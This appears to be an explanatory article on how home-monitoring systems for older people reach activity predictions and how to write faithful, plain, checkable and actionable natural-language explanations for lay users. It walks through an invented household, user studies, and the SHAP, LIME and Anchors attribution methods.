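# Explaining machine-learning predictions to non-experts: natural-language explanations in home and health monitoring

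## How home monitoring reaches a prediction, and who has to understand it

Home monitoring systems use sensors and machine learning to infer what a person is doing at home, or whether their day has departed from its usual pattern. They pass the result to that person or to someone who looks after them. Researchers call the wider field ambient assisted living, and most of it concerns older people who want to keep living independently. *Ambient Assisted Living* (Jovanovic, Mitrov and colleagues, 2022) reviews 108 articles on such systems and describes their two main uses as health monitoring, for instance to prevent falls, and activity recognition, which means inferring from sensor data what a person is doing, such as cooking or sleeping.

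Such a system outputs a prediction, the standard term for any output about a single case, such as the label "cooking" or an alert, whether or not it concerns the future. Increasingly, the prediction comes with a natural-language explanation, which is one or more sentences giving reasons for it. Most readers of these explanations are lay users, such as residents, relatives and paid carers, who rely on the system's output without training in machine learning. Jovanovic and colleagues close their review by asking that future systems explain their decisions to users. How well a system can do that depends a good deal on how it reaches its predictions.

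### From sensor events to a label

A motion sensor fires when someone moves through its field of view. A contact sensor on a door or drawer registers opening and closing, a pressure sensor registers weight on a bed or chair, and a smart plug registers when the kettle or oven is drawing power. Wearables continuously record movement and often heart rate. In *Integrating Temporal Context into Streaming Data for Human Activity Recognition*, Vicini, Rudorfer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual trade-off: cameras give rich data but raise privacy concerns, wearables are accurate but comfort and upkeep make them impractical for long-term use, and motion and contact sensors are cheap and unobtrusive. Data from motion and contact sensors is sparse, though, and a motion sensor in a quiet flat may produce none for hours.

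Take an invented household. A woman in her eighties lives alone, and her daughter lives in another city. The kitchen has a motion sensor, and the drawer where the mother keeps her tablets has a contact sensor. (The drawer also holds plasters and spare batteries.) One morning the system records this:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:02:10 | kitchen motion sensor turned ON |
| 08:02:41 | kitchen medicine drawer OPENED |
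| 08:02:49 | kitchen medicine drawer CLOSED |
| 08:03:30 | kitchen motion sensor turned OFF |

A minute later the daughter's phone shows "taking medicine". The system inferred this from the use of a drawer and a person's movement. No sensor in the flat detects a tablet, a glass of water or a swallow.

(The layout of the log, with room, sensor, event and a time to the second, follows *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026).)

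To turn the log into a message, the software first divides the stream into sensor windows, short stretches of data, and makes one prediction from each. Vicini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of window. Time-based windows all last equally long, which suits an accelerometer that samples at a steady rate. In a quiet flat, however, many of these windows are empty, and longer ones contain several activities. Event-based windows all contain the same number of events. Each new event triggers a new prediction from the latest batch, and the label refers to the activity at the last event. These windows are never empty, but they can cover a long period. The twenty events that end with the drawer opening, for example, may include a trip to the bathroom at six.

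Next the software turns the window into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. In the simplest version, each number is how many times one sensor fired, so the four events above become 2 for kitchen motion, 2 for the medicine drawer and 0 for everything else. This loses the order of events and the time of day. Vicini and colleagues restore some of that information by adding the hour *h* as a pair of numbers, sin(2π*h*/24) and cos(2π*h*/24), which places 23:00 next to midnight instead of at the far end of a scale. They also add a flag for whether the last two events came from different sensors, and weight each sensor by how often it fires just before the one that produced the latest event, so that unrelated rooms count for less.

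A classifier then maps the vector to a label. Theirs is a K-nearest-neighbours classifier, one of the simplest kinds. It stores windows that people have labelled, finds the K stored windows closest to the new one, and assigns the most common label among them. The hypothetical daughter gets the label "taking medicine" because the most similar stored windows carry it. Many other systems use neural networks. *TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to revise an ordinary classifier's labels based on the time of day, recent activity and the resident's known routines.

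Alerts often come from a different calculation, one that needs no activity labels at all. Aman, Kumari and colleagues (2026), in *Routine-Deviation Detection in Smart-Home Sensor Networks Using GRU Prediction*, monitored four older people living independently for 28 days each. A small neural network learned each resident's routine from the first 21 days and then forecast how much activity to expect on each of the last seven. Write *A* for the number of events observed on a day and *Â* for the forecast. The day's deviation score is

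*D* = |*A* − *Â*|

and the system flags the day if *D* reaches a threshold *τ*, set at the 95th percentile of that resident's own scores in the training period. So by construction about one training day in twenty sits at or above the line, whether or not anything was wrong. And because the score compares daily totals, a skipped tablet on an otherwise ordinary day would go unflagged.

Aman and colleagues call a flagged deviation "abnormal behavior" only if an expert has reviewed it and found it meaningful. One resident's bedroom activity crossed the threshold on 30 November and 2 December, but the sensor data could not show why.

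### Why wrong predictions are ordinary

Vicini and colleagues tested methods for labelling events in three flats where the residents had installed the sensor kit themselves. The best method labelled 64%, 65% and 71% of events correctly in the three flats. Nearly half of all events in the data carry the catch-all label "Other", and without them the best scores drop to 45%, 56% and 65%. These 2026 results come from a cheap, self-installed kit that is close to what a telecare service would roll out.

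One cause is that different activities set off the same sensors. As Shi and colleagues point out, a person sitting at the dining table may be eating, working or reading. A motion sensor responds the same way to all three. Kitchen activities are especially easy to confuse. *OrganicHAR* (2026) reports that food preparation was confused with tidying the kitchen and using the sink. *LastAct* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on recordings from real homes. In one home, code-named Aruba, three earlier models labelled between 65% and 87% of dishwashing as meal preparation. The paper's own method recognised half of the dishwashing, but it also labelled 24% of meal preparation as dishwashing.

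Systems recognise medicine-taking less accurately than dishwashing. The standard score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of reported cases that were real with the share of real cases the system found. For the home called Milan, Liu and colleagues had 535 test windows of morning medicine-taking and 113 of evening medicine-taking. Five of their six methods scored 0 on both. The sixth, their own, scored 0.23 on the morning dose and 0 on the evening one. They attribute such failures to how rarely the activity occurs and how faint a trace it leaves in the sensor data. Milan had motion, door and temperature sensors. A contact sensor on the medicine drawer would presumably help a lot, but it would only detect the drawer being opened, so the system would still have to guess whether anyone took a tablet.

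A window can also span more than one activity. With windows of 100 events, Liu and colleagues found that about 56% of windows in the Milan and Aruba homes did so, compared with 34% in a third home and 6% in a fourth. Just after a person switches activities, most of the events in the window still come from the previous one.

A method's accuracy in one home is also a poor guide to its accuracy in another, such as the mother's flat. Shi and colleagues trained four methods on Aruba and tested them on earlier or later weeks from the same home, where all four were correct 85% to 89% of the time. When they trained the methods on Milan and tested them on Aruba, three fell to between 25% and 30%. The fourth, TRACE, which also receives a description of the home and the resident's habits, reached 56%.

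Visitors also make the record harder to interpret. The Aruba resident's children and grandchildren came regularly, and a motion sensor responds the same way to a grandchild as to her. Identifying who set off each sensor is hard enough that Shi and colleagues treat homes with several residents as a separate problem, and Vicini and colleagues limit their work to people living alone. In the invented flat, a home help who opened the drawer to look for a plaster would leave the same four lines in the log.

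### Who reads the message

Aman and colleagues argue that family members, carers and clinicians need the context behind an alert before they can decide whether to act, since a visitor, a holiday or a faulty sensor can produce the same deviation as an illness. But these readers start from very different places. In the invented household they would stand roughly like this:

| Reader | Already knows | Can check | Can do |
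| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother | What she did this morning, if her memory is good | The tablets themselves | Take the dose, correct the record, object to the monitoring |
| The daughter | Her mother's habits and character, but nothing about this morning | Very little without a phone call | Ring, ask a neighbour to look in, or let it pass |
| A paid carer | The care plan and how the flat looked on the last visit | The tablet count, at the next visit | Help with the dose, note a problem, report it |
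| A clinician | What the medicine does and what a missed dose risks, but little about the household | Prescription records, patterns over several weeks | Change the prescription, arrange an assessment |

The mother is best able to check the message and needs it least, at least while her memory holds. She may care more about what the system is telling her daughter. The daughter depends on the message because she cannot see the kitchen, so she will rarely question an explanation that sounds right. The clinician may have no more training in machine learning than the daughter, and would find a month in which the drawer stayed shut every third day more useful than a report about one morning.

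### Explaining one prediction, and explaining the model

*Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (2024) describes an explainable activity recogniser as a system that takes in one window and returns the most likely activity, along with a sentence about the events that mattered most in choosing it. For the daughter, the explanation of one prediction might be "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02 while someone was in the kitchen."

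Explaining the whole model means describing how it behaves across all the windows it will ever see, including which sensors it relies on, which activities it confuses and whether it works at night. An explanation of one prediction can miss serious problems with the model as a whole. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) generated one-prediction sentences for everyday users from recordings of the Milan home. It used feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it moved the model towards or away from its prediction. Such sentences can be accurate about the windows they describe. But the most useful fact about medicine-taking in Milan is that the methods tested there in 2026 almost never recognised it, and no explanation of a single prediction would show that.

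Even for a single prediction, the stated reason may not be the real one. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the model's prediction. It is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction for models that process text, and it applies directly to home monitoring.

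Suppose that in the mother's training data almost every window of kitchen sensor data from around eight in the morning was labelled "taking medicine". The classifier might then predict that label at 08:03 from the hour and the kitchen motion alone, and would have done so even if the medicine drawer had stayed shut. The explanation "because the medicine drawer opened" would be plausible, since it is the reason people would expect, but unfaithful, and the daughter would wrongly believe that the system checks the drawer.

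She could not discover this by reading the sentence more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a persuasive explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs. It is still unclear how faithful language models' explanations of their own answers are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that such explanations can be both coherent and misleading, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that they help in predicting what the model will do.

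Overreliance means accepting a wrong prediction. For example, the home help opened the drawer, the phone shows "taking medicine", and the daughter does not ring. Appropriate reliance means accepting predictions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A daughter who rings every morning regardless of the prediction gains nothing from the system. Accepting every prediction from a fairly good system is not enough either, because the reader is then right only as often as the classifier, which would have been 64 to 71% of the time in the self-installed flats. A false alarm leads to a phone call that reveals the mistake, but a false "taking medicine" leads to nobody doing anything, so the mistake may never be discovered.

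Unfaithful explanations can lead to appropriate reliance rather than overreliance, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a thought experiment. A system explains its reading of a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false.

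## What a lay user needs from an explanation in order to act

Suppose the medicine drawer in the invented flat stays shut one morning. At ten o'clock the daughter's phone shows "no medicine taken", with the explanation "No activation of contact sensor K3 in the current window." Even if this explanation is completely faithful to the model, it is no use to her because she does not know what K3 is, whether it is unusual for K3 to be inactive, or what she should do.

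There is guidance on what would be of use, though much of it concerns something other than home sensors: research on how people explain things to one another, a scoring tool for patient leaflets, and regulators' principles for medical devices. Two studies from 2026 also put questions about explanation to older people themselves. Between them, these sources support five criteria. The explanation should answer the question the reader has, use household words, cite something the reader can check, give a next step, and fit the urgency of the situation. (None of the sources lists these five as a set, so each has to stand on its own evidence.)

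### What older people want explained

Van Leersum (2026), in *What should AI explain to you?*, interviewed 28 people aged 66 to 86 who live in their own homes in the Netherlands, ten of whom received home care. Almost none knew the term "explainable AI", so van Leersum defined it and asked whether they wanted such a thing.

A few people did not want an explanation, because they thought technology works best when people interfere with it least. Some expected that they would never understand one, however good. Others wanted an explanation for themselves, ranging from every last detail to a basic account of the output and what to do with it. Some wanted one that somebody else, such as a care professional, could go through with them. Others thought the person and the system should reach a decision together, with the person free to ask the system questions. Van Leersum does not count how many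 people held each view, but reports that most thought some form of joint decision-making was important.

One participant asked for most of what a lay user needs from an explanation: why the system had reached a decision, what information it had used and what to do with the result, without any mathematics.

The interviews provide limited evidence on home monitoring because they dealt largely with AI in general, often with medical diagnosis. Van Leersum also did not interview relatives, so nobody in the daughter's position was included. But two participants described alerts from their own lives. One woman had agreed to movement sensors from her home care provider. After three days, one of her daughters texted to ask if everything was all right, because the system had not detected her in the living room that morning. The woman had left early to meet a friend. The message frightened her, and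 she had the provider remove everything. She had also disliked the app and worried about privacy. She now sends her daughters a message every morning.

The system in this story was right that she was not in the living room, but the daughter had no explanation that would let her tell an outing from a collapse. If the front door had had a sensor, "The front door opened at 7:50 and nobody has moved indoors since" would probably have been enough.

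The other participant's watch wrongly registered a fall. The participant cancelled the alert in time, but wondered whether their son, who lived some distance away, would otherwise have sent an ambulance.

### Answering the question the reader has

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), the most influential account of what people expect from an explanation, surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, usually what they expected. Miller calls that expected alternative the foil.

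When the drawer stays shut, the daughter's foil (the case she compares today with) is an ordinary morning. "There was movement in the kitchen at 8:02" is true but explains nothing, because there is movement in the kitchen around then every day. She learns what is different from "The medicine drawer usually opens by 8:30 and has not opened today." A sentence that would also have been true on a morning when the expected thing happened cannot explain why today is different.

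Contrastive explanations also make the designer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering a contrastive question requires understanding only how the two cases differ. The explainer can leave out the causes the cases share and doesn't need to know them all.

However, a system can only contrast things its sensors can tell apart. On the morning when the drawer did open and the phone showed "taking medicine", a sceptical daughter might ask why the system chose that label over "looking for a plaster". The drawer opens in both cases, so the log can't distinguish them, and any reason the system gave for its choice would be made up.

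The word "why" can mislead in a similar way. The daughter may want to know why the system sent an alert, or why her mother has not taken her tablets. The shut drawer explains only the alert. Her mother may have overslept, forgotten, or put the tablets by her bed the night before. The sensors cannot distinguish between these possibilities, just as Aman and colleagues' sensors could not show why one resident's bedroom activity had changed. A sentence like "Your mother forgot her tablets" would therefore present a guess about her mother's behaviour as the reason for the alert.

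Miller also finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead select one or two. How many reasons to give is a trade-off between completeness and comprehensibility that needs separate treatment. Miller reports that people also find statistics unsatisfying as reasons unless they come with a cause. For example, "On most mornings with this pattern, no medicine-taking follows" would leave the daughter asking what the pattern was.

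In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of how a sensor-driven system behaved, with automatically generated explanations, and then tested how well they understood the system. Explaining why the system had acted as it did produced better understanding and more trust, while explaining why it had not done something else produced lower understanding, although people still performed adequately.

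This may be compatible with Miller's account, even though a "why not" explanation is all about the foil, the outcome the person expected. Miller's question also covers what happened, which a bare "why not" answer may leave the reader to work out. The sentence about the drawer is probably safer because it includes both.

### Household words

Health services have long had to write for readers without specialist training, and they use a checklist by Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, the *Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool for Printable Materials (PEMAT-P)*. A professional marks each of its 24 items 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree", leaves out those that do not apply, and converts the result to a percentage. Several items concern wording. The material should use common, everyday language, define any medical term, prefer the active voice, keep numbers clear and never expect the reader to do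 a calculation.

Unlike the K3 message, "The medicine drawer in the kitchen has not opened this morning" is in everyday language. One way to test a sentence is to imagine the daughter repeating it over the phone to a neighbour who has a spare key. The words are plain enough if the neighbour would know where to go and what to look at.

An explanation in everyday words can still mislead if it claims more than the sensors detected. A designer who replaces "contact sensor K3 activated" with "your mother took her tablets" makes the message easier to read but also changes the claim, because the sensor did not detect her taking them. The designer should instead write "the medicine drawer opened", which is just as easy to read and claims only what happened.

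Whether an explanation is plain also depends on the reader. The international standard ISO 24495-1 (2023) defines plain language as language that lets its intended readers find what they need, understand it and use it. Similarly, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of joint principles from the American, Canadian and British medical-device regulators, recommends a level of detail that suits the audience and accepts that technical language may suit specialised clinicians. The mother's clinician might want "drawer opened on 20 of the last 30 mornings", but that wouldn't suit a ten o'clock notification on the daughter's lock screen.

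*What Is the PEMAT?*, a guide from AHRQ, the American health agency that commissioned the tool, warns that material can score high on understandability and still be inaccurate, and recommends testing it with patients. "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02" would get the same score even if the drawer had never opened. The tool is also meant for leaflets and videos, so applying it to a phone alert goes beyond its intended use. Its items on section headings and summaries, for instance, do not apply to very short materials.

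### Something the reader can check

A reader can catch a mistake only if the explanation mentions something she can check or ask about. If a daughter reads "The medicine drawer opened once this morning, at 8:02, for eight seconds," she can phone her mother and ask whether she was in the kitchen then, whether she opened the drawer herself, and what she wanted from it. If the home help had opened it to get a plaster, the daughter would probably find out. "Your mother's morning was out of the ordinary" doesn't tell her what to ask about.

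A reader can test a sentence on this point by trying to name an observation that would show it to be wrong. The sentence about the drawer would be wrong if nobody had gone near it, but it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict "out of the ordinary."

The mother, the carer and the daughter cannot all check the same things, so the most useful fact to cite differs between them. This is one consequence of what Miller calls the social side of explanation, in which people fit an explanation to what they believe the other person already knows. A system that sends all three the same sentence does not make this adjustment.

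Some of van Leersum's participants wanted to be able to check too. One, discussing AI test results, thought a person must be able to verify them and would have liked to see whether a laboratory technician agreed. In their principles, FDA and its partners similarly consider it valuable to share a device's "logic", meaning information about how it reached its output, when this is available and easily understood. They reason that it helps people assess the output critically. They also recommend disclosing known biases and failure modes. For the drawer, that would mean telling the daughter at the start that the system cannot distinguish someone fetching tablets from someone fetching batteries.

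These principles are advice, and their text calls them considerations. A drawer sensor sold as a household convenience may not count as a medical device. Binding rules are still being developed. The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices over their whole life, including transparency, and MedTech Dive has reported that the agency plans to issue a final version. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of regulators, has a section on transparency and labelling. According to RAPS's *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*, the draft names patients and lay users among those whose oversight is crucial throughout a device's life. Lay users would probably need explanations they can check to provide that oversight.

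However, confirming the fact in the sentence does not show that the model used it. The drawer may have opened at 8:02 without affecting the prediction.

### A next step

The leaflet checklist scores understandability and actionability separately, which matters because a sentence can score very well on one and zero on the other. AHRQ defines a material as actionable when people of varying health literacy "can identify what they can do based on the information presented".

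An alert that reads "The medicine drawer usually opens by 8:30 and has not opened today" is easy to understand, but it leaves the daughter to work out how to respond. Shoemaker and colleagues list seven items for rating actionability, two of which, on calculations and charts, do not apply here. A strict rater would give the alert 0 out of 5 on the rest. Adding "Please ring your mother. Ask her to look in the drawer and see whether today's tablets are still there" raises the score to 3 out of 5, or 60%, because the new text names an action, addresses the reader directly and breaks the action into steps. The other two points are for a practical tool, such as a checklist, and for a picture, and an alert does not need either.

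A message meets this criterion if, after one reading, the reader can say what she will do next and is able to do it. "Check the tablet count" meets it for a carer who is due at noon, but not for a daughter in another city.

An instruction can also be clear and feasible but dangerous. "Your mother has missed her tablets. Ask her to take them now" would do well on the checklist, but it could lead to a double dose. The drawer may have stayed shut because she took the tablets out the night before, and she may have already swallowed them. Current methods recognise medicine-taking poorly, so the next step in a message like this should be to find out what happened. Any decision about a late dose can wait until that is known and someone who knows the medicine can advise.

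### Fitting the urgency of the situation

The same drawer can produce an urgent message. Suppose it has opened three times in half an hour, and the mother has been confused lately. "Your mother told us she likes to take her tablets after breakfast, and today looks a little different" buries the problem. "The medicine drawer has opened three times since 8:00. Please ring your mother now" does not. A reasonable test is to read only the first few words, as they would appear on a locked phone, and ask whether the reader could tell if the message can wait until lunch. (The regulators' principles also recommend putting content in order of importance, and giving targeted warnings at high-risk moments.)

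The bad sentence also relies on something the mother once told the system, whereas the good one relies on what a sensor is detecting now. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested this difference in evidence with 140 older adults in the United States, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Their average age was 66. Participants watched storyboards made of illustrated scenes with recorded speech. In each one, a voice assistant named Robin gives a reminder or an alert to Arthur, an older man living alone, and then gives a reason for it.

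Four of the eight situations were routine, such as meals, exercise and errands, and four were emergencies, such as fire hazards and health incidents. For each situation, the researchers prepared one reason from Arthur's past conversations with Robin and another from live sensors or a wearable. For instance, when Robin reminds Arthur to take the rubbish out, the reason from conversation is that he prefers to do it on Thursday mornings after breakfast, and the reason from sensors is that there has been movement in the kitchen and the bin is full. Every participant saw all 16 storyboards. After each group of four, they rated Robin's empathy, likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, how far they would rely on it, whether they would adopt it, and how satisfying its explanations were.

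For routine reminders, the source of the reason made no detectable difference on any of these measures. In emergencies, live sensor evidence modestly raised every rating except empathy. Self-reported reliance rose by 0.36 points, satisfaction by 0.39 and trust by 0.25, all on five-point scales, and intention to adopt rose by 0.55 on a seven-point scale. Mathur and colleagues suggest that either source can explain why a reminder came now, while an emergency calls for something observable. That seems right, because a habit Arthur mentioned last month may be a good reason for a reminder but is poor evidence that the stove is on now.

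Some participants' comments fit this explanation. One participant preferred the version with "verifiable data input", but others who liked sensor evidence also worried about privacy and excessive monitoring.

The study's main weakness is that Robin's sensors were never wrong. In a real home they often would be, and a wrong reading could do the most harm in an emergency. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people would have relied as heavily on stale or false sensor evidence. The participants were also more used to technology than many people who receive telecare. They were comfortable enough with it to take online studies, and 84% had more than a little experience with voice assistants.

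### Whether warm wording is a benefit or a risk

The study also varied how Robin spoke. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote each reason in four personalities, and each participant heard only one, with 35 people per group. Robin was warm, blunt, lively or reserved (in the paper's terms, high or low in agreeableness, or high or low in extraversion). The facts and the synthetic voice were the same in all four. When the bin is full, warm Robin ends with "I thought a reminder while you are nearby might be helpful", and blunt Robin ends with "Take it out now."

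Warm Robin scored higher than blunt Robin on six of the seven measures, including trust and reliance. The gap is moderate. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the warm version would give the higher trust rating about two times in three. The exception was perceived intelligence, but more than half of the answers on that scale were at the maximum, so a difference would have been hard to detect. A test across all four personalities at once found a reliable difference only in likeability, so the evidence for trust and reliance comes from the direct comparison of warm with blunt.

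Lively and reserved Robin did not differ overall. But trust rose by 0.31 points when the reserved version cited live sensor evidence instead of past conversation, compared with a change of −0.03 for the lively version. Mathur and colleagues tentatively suggest that short, factual sentences may present a sensor reading more directly as evidence.

Without a neutral version for comparison, the result could equally mean that warmth raises trust or that bluntness lowers it. The comments lean towards the second explanation, since people called blunt Robin "rude", "condescending" and "snarky". If that is the whole effect, the only lesson for designers is to avoid insulting people, which few people would dispute.

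There is a good case for going further. Someone who feels nagged may stop listening to the system or have it taken out, and so miss even its correct alerts. One participant in the warm group felt that Robin's phrasing did not make Arthur "feel less capable of managing things", which matters a good deal to someone trying to keep living alone. Mathur and colleagues recommend building warmth into even brief explanations for older adults.

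It is worrying that trust and reliance changed while the evidence stayed the same. Wording that makes people more willing to accept a prediction will presumably do so whether the prediction is right or wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system is right 70 times in 100, and a reader accepts 60% of its predictions whether they are right or wrong. She accepts 42 right ones and 18 wrong ones. If friendlier wording raises her acceptance to 80%, she accepts 56 right ones and 24 wrong ones. She now makes the correct choice 62 times instead of 54, but she also accepts six more wrong predictions.

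Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether accepting the message leads to a phone call, which will expose any mistake.

The study cannot show how large this effect would be in practice, because it used storyboards and questionnaires about a fictional man's assistant and did not observe anyone relying on a real one. Measuring the effect would require experiments in which people have to act on predictions, some of which are wrong. Until such evidence exists for home alerts, it seems sensible to use a warm tone in messages that send the reader to check something, and a plain tone in messages that might stop her from checking. For example, "Good news, your mum has had her tablets!" is friendlier than "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02", but if the home help opened the drawer to look for a plaster, the friendlier message could wrongly reassure the reader.

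## Working out which sensor events drove the prediction

An explanation that cites the medicine drawer is faithful only if data from the drawer's sensor affected the prediction. So the software has to find out which events in the window affected the prediction before it writes the explanation.

For a K-nearest-neighbours classifier, someone could look up the stored windows that determined the label, but a neural network has no equivalent. Devleena Das and colleagues built a neural network for *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, which tried to explain an older person's activities to a remote carer. The network takes in 990 values (33 sensors, once a minute for half an hour) and returns a probability for each of ten activities. It calculates these probabilities using thousands of learned weights, and nobody can find the reason for a prediction by reading them.

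LIME, SHAP and Anchors, the three methods they compared, leave the network closed. Each one changes the input, reruns the classifier and records how the output moves. Suppose the software does this with the morning on which the mother's drawer opened, hiding one or both of the main events:

| Events the classifier receives | Probability of "taking medicine" |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Drawer only | 0.50 |
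| Kitchen motion only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

(The numbers are as invented as the household.) The three methods would do rather different things with this table.

### SHAP

The drawer's share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.80 depends on which other events the classifier already has. The drawer adds 0.40 on its own, but 0.60 if the kitchen motion is already included. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, calculates a single share for each event using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the events in every possible order, records how much each one changes the prediction when it is added, and averages those changes for each event.

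| Order | Drawer adds | Kitchen motion adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, then kitchen | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Kitchen, then drawer | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The two values sum to 0.70, which is exactly the rise. Exact Shapley values always add up in this way, whatever the classifier.

For more than two events, write *v*(*S*) for the probability when the classifier receives only the events in the set *S*, and *n* for the number of events. The Shapley value of event *i* is

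φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other events. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the events in *S* come before *i*. With two events it is always ½, so the drawer gets ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.50.

Shapley values can expose an unfaithful explanation. For example, the classifier that uses the hour and the kitchen motion but ignores the drawer might give the four probabilities as 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.80. The drawer then adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0, and a system that reported the values accurately would not give the drawer as a reason.

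SHAP values don't show how events interact, though. In the first table, the two events together raise the probability by 0.70, but the drawer event alone would raise it by only 0.40 and the kitchen event alone by 0.10. The other 0.20 comes from the combination, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only "drawer 0.50, kitchen 0.20" can't tell that the drawer event raises the probability more when someone is in the kitchen.

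The "drawer only" row can also describe an unrealistic morning, in which the drawer opens in an empty kitchen. This happens because a neural network needs a value for every input, so SHAP typically fills a hidden input with values from other recorded windows and averages the results. The classifier will return a probability for such a morning, but its training data probably included no such morning, and the drawer's score depends partly on that probability.

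SHAP also starts from the classifier's output with no information about the morning, here 0.10, whereas the daughter compares the morning with an ordinary one. An event with a high Shapley value may therefore be one she would expect on an ordinary morning.

With 990 inputs, the number of possible sets has 299 digits, so in practice SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample of those sets, which still requires rerunning the model many times.

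### LIME

LIME is slightly older and a good deal faster. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a classifier may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. So LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood and reads the reasons off the simple model:

1. Describe the window as a list of switches, one for each event that occurred, all set to 1.
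2. Make many variants by setting random selections of the switches to 0.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and keep the probabilities.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how closely it resembles the real window.
5. Find the weighted sum of switches that best reproduces the probabilities, using no more than *K* switches.

The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks

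ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *x* is the window, *f* is the classifier, and *G* is the collection of simple models on offer. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than *K* switches, which simply rules such models out. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the classifier nearby:

*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

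The sum runs over the variants, each of which appears both as the classifier's input, *z*, and as a row of switches, *z*′. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the variant's distance *D* from the real window, *x*, grows, and σ controls how quickly.

For the mother's morning there are only four variants. Suppose the real window has weight 1, the two windows with one event hidden have weight ½, and the empty one has weight ¼. If the sum may also include a constant, the best fit is roughly

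*g* = 0.01 + 0.53 × drawer + 0.23 × kitchen

LIME ranks the events in the same order as SHAP, with slightly different scores. These scores don't add up to the 0.70 rise, and the fitted sum gives 0.78 for the real window, where the classifier gave 0.80. The sum can't match the classifier at every point, because adding a fixed score for each of the two events can't express that the drawer counts for more when someone is in the kitchen. The scores would also change with different weights.

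The error is small here, but it can be larger in other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They point out that one can measure the error on the variants and show it to the user. The switches may also be unable to express what the model relies on. Their example is a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain because the colour is everywhere. In a home, a classifier might rely on the order of two events, which switches could not express if they recorded only whether each event happened.

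### Anchors

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) produces a rule instead of scores. The rule is a short list of conditions. As long as they hold, the prediction nearly always stays the same, whatever else changes in the window.

Say that the software makes many random variants of the mother's window in which the drawer still opens, and the classifier labels 78% of them "taking medicine". That figure is the precision of the rule "the drawer opened". If the designer has asked for 95%, the rule fails. The software adds a condition, "and there was movement in the kitchen", and now 97% of the matching variants keep the label, so this rule passes. The price is coverage, the share of all variants to which the rule applies, which falls with every added condition. Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough:

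maximise cov(*R*) over rules *R* with P(prec(*R*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ is the precision the designer requires. The δ accounts for the software testing only a sample of variants, which means it can estimate a rule's precision with confidence but not certainty. To choose which candidate rules to test more, the software uses a method developed for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must choose among a row of slot machines. The method gives more trials to the options that look promising.

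A rule of this kind could be very useful to the daughter. "Whenever the medicine drawer opens and someone is moving in the kitchen, the system reports that your mother is taking medicine" makes it fairly obvious that a home help looking for a plaster would set off the same message, which a list of scores would not show. But the sentences that Das and colleagues generated replace "whenever" with an ordinary "because". They also cut long rules to the first three conditions, which may no longer be enough to keep the prediction the same.

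### The three methods in one home

Das and colleagues tested these methods on recordings from the Milan home in the public CASAS collection. The recordings cover 92 days and come from 28 motion sensors, three door sensors and two temperature sensors. Their classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. It reached an average F1 score of 0.69 (69 on the 0 to 100 scale) across ten activities, so the predictions being explained were often wrong.

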